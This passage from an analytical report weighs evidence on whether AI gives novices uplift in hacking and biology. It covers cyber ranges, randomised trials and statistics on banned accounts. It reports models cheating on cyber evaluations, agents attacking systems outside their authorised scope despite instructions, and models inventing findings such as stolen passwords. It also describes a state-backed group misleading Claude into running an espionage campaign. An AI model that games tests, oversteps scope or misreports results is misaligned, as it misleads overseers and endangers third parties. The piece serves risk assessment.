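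The retest also included no novices. It compared agents run by researchers in 2026 with people using chatbots in 2025, so it doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense. The researchers knew the challenges and could presumably tell a stuck process from a slow one. Novices in the biology study mentioned earlier often did worse with a model than the model did alone, and the same could happen here. Still, the requests were so simple that most novices would probably succeed at these particular challenges if they could get the agent running.

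In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. If RAND counted that run in the total, its cost figure is slightly too low. The incident also suggests that if a company doesn't fully clean up after a break-in, a later attacker's agent may be able to continue from where the first one stopped.

A larger problem is that the targets were practice systems with nobody defending them. A security team might have noticed the agent in its first few minutes and cut it off. The researchers also had no reason to fear arrest, and did not have to choose a victim, hide their identity or make money from the break-in. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, though such tests cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attacks alone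 does not measure.

They nevertheless think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". An unpatched system is one whose owner has not installed the fix for a known flaw. The conclusion seems sound, because the agent does not have to discover anything new and often nobody is monitoring these systems, but it does not imply that a novice could take over a well-run company.

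### When practice challenges get too easy

Capture-the-flag challenges have long been a standard test of AI hacking because they are cheap to run and a computer can mark them. They are now close to saturation, where the best models score too highly for a test to distinguish them.

AI models improved quickly at hacking. Anthropic entered Claude in a March 2025 contest aimed at high-school students, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th out of 10,460 teams. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50 per cent by late 2025. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with one to three years of security experience, while expert-level tasks call for ten years or more. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73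 per cent of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

By May 2026 AISI was running out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest ones, which take a human expert up to 12 hours. Without AISI's usual limit on how much computing a model can use per task, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the models could handle.

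High scores can also exaggerate ability, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An attacker wouldn't care whether an agent broke in by the intended method, but a shortcut that exists only in the test is no use against a real target.

For low-skill attackers, the scores matter less than what the challenges leave out. Even an expert-level challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to move between machines and keep track of what they have found. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. Both start with the attacker already inside the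 network.

Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not deliberately build in a way through, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 of 32 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
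| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved the challenges in RAND's retest for less than $20, yet on average it got only halfway through a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network (first row). So in early 2026, a novice with a public agent could probably exploit a known flaw, but could not count on the agent to take over the whole network behind it.

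By December 2026, the strongest models could do that in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run without human help, and found routes that AISI had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

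AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same performance. The best open-weight model is a better indication of what an attacker could do without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released the month before, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on tasks that test individual skills. So when RAND published its retest, a model that anyone could download may already have been able to solve similar challenges. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $6 per task against $15 for Opus 4.6.

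Downloadable models have kept improving since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights were released in November matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither finished AISI's hardest range.

The lack of defenders is a serious limitation of the ranges. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can make repeated noisy attempts without consequence, whereas in a monitored network each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which would directly test how agents perform against active defenses.

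### Does the person still matter?

Agents can now do most of the technical work, but it is less clear whether a person with no training can get the best out of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look overnight for flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. By morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw.

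These engineers were asking for something much harder than RAND's challenges, which were exercises designed to have a solution. A month earlier, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits by itself was close to zero. In one comparison, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

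The engineers' story is an anecdote, though. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried or how many failed. People who build software at an AI company are also far from average novices, even if they have never studied security. And the price of one successful run can understate what it cost to find a flaw. In a separate search of one operating system, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, and about a thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so ordinary attackers could not repeat the experiment at the time.

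No published trial seems to have randomly assigned complete novices to work with or without the agents of late 2026. The closest is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The study matched 40 people into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose that model partly because it rarely refused to help with authorised testing. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company.

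All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, which faced the internet. Of those with AI, 65 per cent also found a weakness in the internal network, compared with 15 per cent of those without it. The difference of 50 percentage points has a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 76 points (ignoring the pairing), so this trial was big enough to detect it despite being a quarter of the size of RAND's. Participants with AI also reported an average of 15.3 valid weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for the others.

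There is a hint that AI narrowed skill differences even among these experienced people. The median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without it, but the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, compared with a best of 135 with it. One exceptional person could account for the top score, and Yu and colleagues had no beginners for comparison.

The same agent, running by itself for the same length of time, never got into the internal network. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant with AI, but it kept working on one outer system without making progress. A participant whose agent was stuck on that system told it to go back to a different target, and the agent got through. Participants intervened about 57 times each on average, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do next.

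In another case, the agent reported that it had run out of options. The participant told it to search more widely, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another participant, whose agent had also stalled, accepted its judgement and stopped. A novice would probably be more likely to stop, because they would have little basis for doubting the agent. On this evidence, the skill that remains valuable is judging when to persist and where to look next, and beginners have less of it than experienced testers.

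The evidence is thin, though, because Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, and an agent that succeeds half the time would also fail a single run half the time. The two Astra models got through Zero Energy without any steering, which suggests that stronger models need much less of it. Experience could therefore be a real advantage with a cheap model but only a small one with the best models. A trial that gave both kinds of model to novices and professionals would help settle this.

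The agents also made participants' attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with AI, 12 got in through the same application, so a company could have stopped nearly all of these attacks by fixing one weakness. Two of the people who succeeded without AI used a different route, which nobody with AI managed to exploit. These results support the suggestion that novices who rely on the same model will tend to fail at the same barriers.

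AI also led participants to attack systems they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts, and the group without it made 8. Some agents did this despite explicit instructions to stay within the authorised networks. Criminals may also care which systems an agent attacks, because attacks on other systems could cause damage they never intended and give more people a chance to notice. A novice who can't follow what the agent is doing may not realise it has attacked other systems until after someone else notices.

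## Biology trials with novices

In biology, unlike hacking, a novice still has to understand a model's advice and carry it out by hand in a laboratory. Two trials from February 2026, both using models from mid-2025, tested different parts of this and got seemingly contradictory results. In one, novices working in a laboratory with AI were no more likely to complete the work than those with only the internet. In the other, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer tasks.

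### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* at Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI's abilities in synthetic biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some theory. The researchers randomly gave 77 people the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet. To measure what the models could do, they turned off the classifiers that companies run to catch dangerous biology questions.

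Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a method, learn the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors then judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

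The main measure was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site published these completion rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
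| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where P was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The researchers excluded almost the same number of absentees from each group, 13 and 12, which makes bias from leaving them out less likely. A bigger concern is that they tested several tasks in two ways each, so one significant result by chance would not be very surprising. People with AI also succeeded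 at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

### Why a modest benefit could still exist

Only nine people finished all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also expected much higher rates than the trial found. At the observed rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a small one.

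If AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, which is Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core tasks using a more sensitive method, the rate would rise from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent. About seven people in the AI group would then be expected to finish, but four did. Chance would produce a shortfall that large about one time in five. A trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size.

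The more sensitive analysis used a statistical model of all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and individual skill. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling, and the estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. Much of its information also probably comes from the easier tasks, where enough people succeeded for a meaningful comparison.

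Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones and the same people attempted all the tasks, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be from 22 independent comparisons. Using a method that accounts for the order of the steps, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. People with AI were also more likely to start a task, which resembles the onboarding effect in RAND's hacking trial.

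AI probably helped these novices somewhat, mostly by helping them start and get further. A true fivefold or tenfold effect on the whole sequence looks very unlikely.

Without AI, five people with little laboratory experience taught themselves all three core tasks in eight weeks from ordinary websites and videos. The same few people seem to have done well at everything. In the internet group, 12 per cent produced the virus and 18 per cent assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, only about 2 per cent would have managed both, but 6.6 per cent did. People who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at growing cells, and this link was about as strong with AI as without it. There is little sign here of the skill-levelling that appeared in the hacking trials, though Hong and colleagues could check for it on only one task and their participants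 were all beginners.

None of the nine came close to making a weapon. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one project. The researchers simplified the DNA work, and the harmless virus is easier to make than some viruses that cause disease.

### Novices on written and computer tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and elsewhere gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks. The problems were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, with no laboratory work. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, and others required writing code to design something.

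Average accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with the internet only and a little over 17 per cent for novices with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups and is larger than the ratio of their success rates. The gain is very large by the standards of uplift studies, but novices with AI still got most of these problems wrong.

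On a set of questions about practical virology, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10 to 41 per cent with AI, and experts scored 31 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, experts scored 33 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent.

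The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. The study therefore did not compare novices with experts who also had AI, or who had more time. Written questions also fail to measure many of the skills that make an expert dangerous or useful, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong.

The trial was in effect two studies with different participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Each person served as their own comparison, which is efficient, but the researchers fixed the order instead of randomising it. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and each usually did one long coding task.

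Ten people can answer many questions, so the written test scores may be quite precise for those ten, but they are a small sample of the world's novices. Most of them were paid staff working in person, and some participants across the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts. An ordinary person might get less out of the same models, while a determined attacker who practised for months might get more.

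AI did not help on one benchmark, a long virology design problem on which the internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suggest that this made the task one of reading rather than searching for information. If so, a good part of AI's advantage on the other tests may have come from finding the right source, which a patient person could do without AI. I would be careful about relying on one benchmark, though.

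 The researchers had also left out part of the instructions for this problem by accident, and some models refused to help with it.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. On another benchmark, the scores were about 61 and 42 per cent. Novices with AI beat the best model on one very difficult general exam, by 28 to 21 per cent. That result is hard to interpret because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

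Novices sometimes reject a model's correct answer because they know little biology, although checking is usually sensible. About 83 per cent of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Novices were also overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for people without AI. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test can waste a week of work in a laboratory before anyone notices.

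### Why good answers did not become good experiments

Hong and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the laboratory than the written results suggested. If those results had carried over directly, the effect should have been larger than 3.4 times, because gains multiply over the many decisions in a long experiment. Something that AI barely improved was probably holding most people back.

Hands-on skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, is usually suggested as what holds novices back. In Active Site's eight-week trial, participants both with and without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, so some could have got more visual help than they did. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced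 that it would have helped.

But the trial gives a reason to doubt that hands-on skill explains all of the results. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it requires that skill, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without a teacher. DNA assembly depends more on planning, and fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the explanation in the participants' conversations with the models. They and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined a computer-only step of the DNA task, in which participants choose what to assemble and how. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants who reached this step with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle.

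Many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded. If 12 of them did, the success rate for the manual part was about 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 had a workable plan.

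This allows a rough estimate of what better advice could have done. If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32 per cent of the AI group, would have completed the task. The actual rates were 16 per cent with AI and 18 per cent without it. The estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right were likely to be more careful or more able than the rest. It also covers only one task, and a better plan for assembling DNA would not help someone who cannot keep cells alive.

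Bad questions seem to have been part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models were much less reliable when a participant's request was poorly written. Benchmark questions come from experts, who use the right terms and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out a fact that determines the answer, and then be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. The people who used AI most were also not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

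Whether novices fail because of bad advice or a lack of manual skill matters a lot for predicting how later models will change the results. Better models can reduce bad advice and make up for some bad questions, but they have much less effect on how steadily a person works at a bench.

### Smaller trials and trials on paper

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, preceded Active Site's trial and was far smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get common bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

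If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had succeeded. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Experts briefly helped anyone who was stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

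The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers can learn more about uplift from such observations than from significance tests on small groups. That is reasonable for groups of ten, but Active Site later showed that it is possible to run a trial large enough to rule out big effects.

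Most other trials have asked people to write a plan and experts to grade it. RAND published one of the first in 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (P = 0.64). With 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

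By contrast, Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 in a 2025 Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result was one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards. They note that earlier trials of this sort had only about 8 to 10 participants. In groups that small, one or two unusually good plans can change the ratio a great deal, so the 2.53 figure is better treated as a warning sign than as a measurement.

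Gupta and colleagues' own study at Amazon was much larger, with 139 people in its biology section, and found no material uplift there. Uplift counted as material only if AI improved a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising an old one. A smaller benefit could have failed that test. The model apparently taught well at times without its students producing workable plans. Expert graders rated its instruction as equal to an expert's in 19 per cent of biology cases, but they put the average chance that a plan would lead to the release of a weapon at only about 7 per cent.

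Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows the same gap more sharply. Beam, an open-weight model, by itself scored 52 per cent on a current version of the virology test that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with 21 per cent for experts. On the test about human pathogens it scored 61 per cent, about twice the expert figure. Reflection AI then gave Beam to ten people without science backgrounds and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to ten more. Each person had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

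Refusals may explain part of this. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused fewer than 36 per cent. A novice could score zero because the model refused to give answers it was able to give, or because the novice could not use the answers.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense. The zeros still suggest that AI did not raise the typical participant's score, since nobody could have scored lower without it. However, one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is fair when comparing averages. But when a single success could be catastrophic, this person's result is the most important in the study. One strong result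 among 20 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 22 per cent, and without a comparison group the trial cannot show whether that person needed the model.

### What has changed since mid-2025

As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study, and Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

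The delay is partly practical. Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site trial, writes for the research organisation METR that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out during that time. He would like to see such trials about every six months, with companies relying on quicker benchmarks in between. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run the trials well, rather than money.

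The evidence about newer models is indirect so far. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

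Planning a whole experiment is still hard for the best models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether models can design complete procedures for DNA work. The strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 out of 50 at least once. Most failures were errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch, and few were due to missing basic knowledge. A novice with ten plans would struggle to tell which few of them work.

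This is compatible with the improvement Rodriguez and colleagues found, since choosing the right materials is one of many decisions in a full protocol.

Working from real results may be even harder. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built on figures from published papers may miss. In November, OpenAI released a set of 100 routine tasks to test how models handle such results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three other new tests. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow. All of these tests measure the model alone.

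Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than at the desk. These professionals already have the manual skill that novices lack, which suggests that the waiting and repetition in physical work limit how much advice can speed it up.

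A repeat of Active Site's trial with current models would probably find a larger benefit than 1.42 times on tasks that depend on planning, such as assembling DNA. Whether many more people would complete the whole sequence is much less clear, because only 18 per cent of the AI group produced the virus and nobody has worked out how many of the rest failed because of bad advice. Participants' familiarity with AI has also changed. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in 2025, but someone who has used these tools daily for a year may ask much better questions.

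Experts in neighbouring fields may also deserve closer attention than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on what a person already knows, and that such experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone trained in another branch of biology already has practical laboratory skills and can recognise a bad answer, so AI might supply most of what they lack. However, there are far fewer such people than novices. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, though experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to score than success at a known procedure.

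## What accounts banned by AI companies show

The volunteers in these trials meant no harm. AI companies' records of banned accounts cover people who apparently did, though without a comparison group.

Automated systems usually flag suspicious requests first, and investigators at the company then look at what else the account has done. If they conclude that the user was breaking the rules, the company closes the account and may later classify what the user was trying to do. The published results describe only the users the company noticed, in categories it chose.

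The most detailed statistics come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the methods in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

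| What people used the model for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after getting in | 6.5% |

Most people wanted help building malicious tools and hiding them. Only 54 of the 832 used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network they had entered (lateral movement). Few attackers may have got that far, or those who did may have had other tools for it. The bans may also explain some of the gap, since someone who loses an account while still writing malware can't later use that account inside a victim's network.

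The counts don't show whether the malware worked or whether anyone used it.

### A score for concern

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply their factors, as the earlier formula for expected attacks does.

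Multiplying the scores would hide cases that Anthropic wants to find. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working program that could spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so the multiplied score would be zero, even though the user now has a dangerous tool. Another example is a person who has clearly set out to build malware and succeeded, but has no known victim yet.

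Adding the parts can give very different cases the same score. If each part ran from 0 to 100 and the score were their average, the accidental toolmaker might get 0 for threat profile and 90 for each of the other two parts, for a score of 60. A committed criminal who got only moderate help might also score 60, with 90 for threat profile and 45 for each of the others. A security team would want to know about both, but the criminal is more likely to attack someone. Guru and colleagues accept this trade-off and say that the scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

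About 80 per cent of the accounts misused the agent Claude Code. People who used only agents had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat window. But when RAND retested its hacking challenges, agents could finish attacks that novices with chatbots almost never finished. If the risk score tracked what people could actually accomplish, it would probably have differed between the two groups.

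### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues report that a majority of all accounts in the second half scored medium, so at most about 6 per cent scored high or critical.

A fairly small change in the underlying scores can also produce a rise like this if many accounts score close to the threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), raising the average by about 6 points would be enough.

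Better detection could produce the same rise without any change in the attackers. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk people misuse the model in each half-year. In the first, the company bans 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the higher-risk group, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then improves its detection of serious attacks. In the second half-year it again bans 200 of the low-risk group but 250 of the higher-risk group, which raises the higher-risk share to 56 per cent.

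Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, but they argue that behaviour also changed, because more people with low or middling skill were using the model during live break-ins. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts, rose by 8.9 per cent, and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent. Phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and tool development by 12 per cent.

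These changes are all towards later stages of an attack, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold increase in the share of risky accounts. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Some real increase seems likely because AI agents were improving quickly during the year, but the study can't show how much of the rise was real.

The data on banned accounts also can't show that more people are misusing AI. Guru and colleagues say in their first finding that the number is growing, but their evidence is shares of a selected group. They don't give the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for hacking, and a share can rise while the total falls.

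### Is skill a weak guide to risk?

The study's most important claim about low-skill attackers is that a person's technical skill is only weakly related to how much risk they pose when they use AI. The risk score includes technical sophistication, so comparing the two directly would be circular. Guru and colleagues therefore compared technical sophistication with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score.

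Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Without AI, a novice would presumably have tried far fewer. Help Net Security covered the study under the headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, which goes further than the data because they cover what people used the model for, not which attacks succeeded.

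Using the model inside a victim's network did distinguish the high scorers. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

The scoring method may also explain part of the low correlation. One part of the score is how much the model contributed, and a model can contribute more to someone who knows less. Suppose an expert and a novice both end up with the same working malware, but the novice needed the model for all of it and the expert for only a tenth. The novice scores higher on contribution, which lowers the correlation even if experts do more damage overall.

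The way Anthropic chose the accounts could further lower the correlation between skill and danger. The 832 accounts are the ones with enough detail to classify, and a beginner who asks two questions, gets refused and leaves won't provide much. In an invented group of 400 attackers, 150 of the 200 skilled attackers are dangerous, compared with 50 of the 200 unskilled ones, so the correlation is 0.5. If two-thirds of the harmless unskilled attackers are left out because they left too little evidence, the correlation among the rest falls to 0.25. If two-thirds of the skilled and dangerous attackers also avoid detection, it falls to zero.

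Errors could also push the correlation up. Anthropic rated skill and danger based on the same activity, and an assessor who is impressed by someone's code may rate everything else about them as more threatening.

So the figure of 0.28 is weak evidence that skill no longer matters for doing real damage. The similar number of techniques used by novices and experts is more informative, because it suggests that AI lets unskilled people at least attempt most of what skilled people do. But those novices are also a selected group. They persisted long enough to leave a detailed record, many of them perhaps because the model was working well for them.

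### An espionage campaign with ordinary techniques

Guru and colleagues support their argument with a case Anthropic had already made public. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how what the company believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations that year. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

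The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools. Its techniques alone would have placed it in the middle of the 832 accounts.

The difference was in how the group connected the tools. It built a framework that broke each attack into small jobs, gave them to copies of Claude, tracked the results and determined when to move to the next stage. The operators chose the targets, misled the model about the purpose of the work and approved important steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the human operator spent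 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings.

This is good evidence that a list of techniques is a poor measure of danger, but much weaker evidence that skill is unimportant. The people behind the campaign were well resourced and professionally organised, and building a system that could run several attacks at once takes technical skill. They also had to deal with exaggerated and sometimes invented findings from the model, such as stolen passwords that didn't work. An experienced operator would know to test the passwords, but a novice might trust them and waste days.

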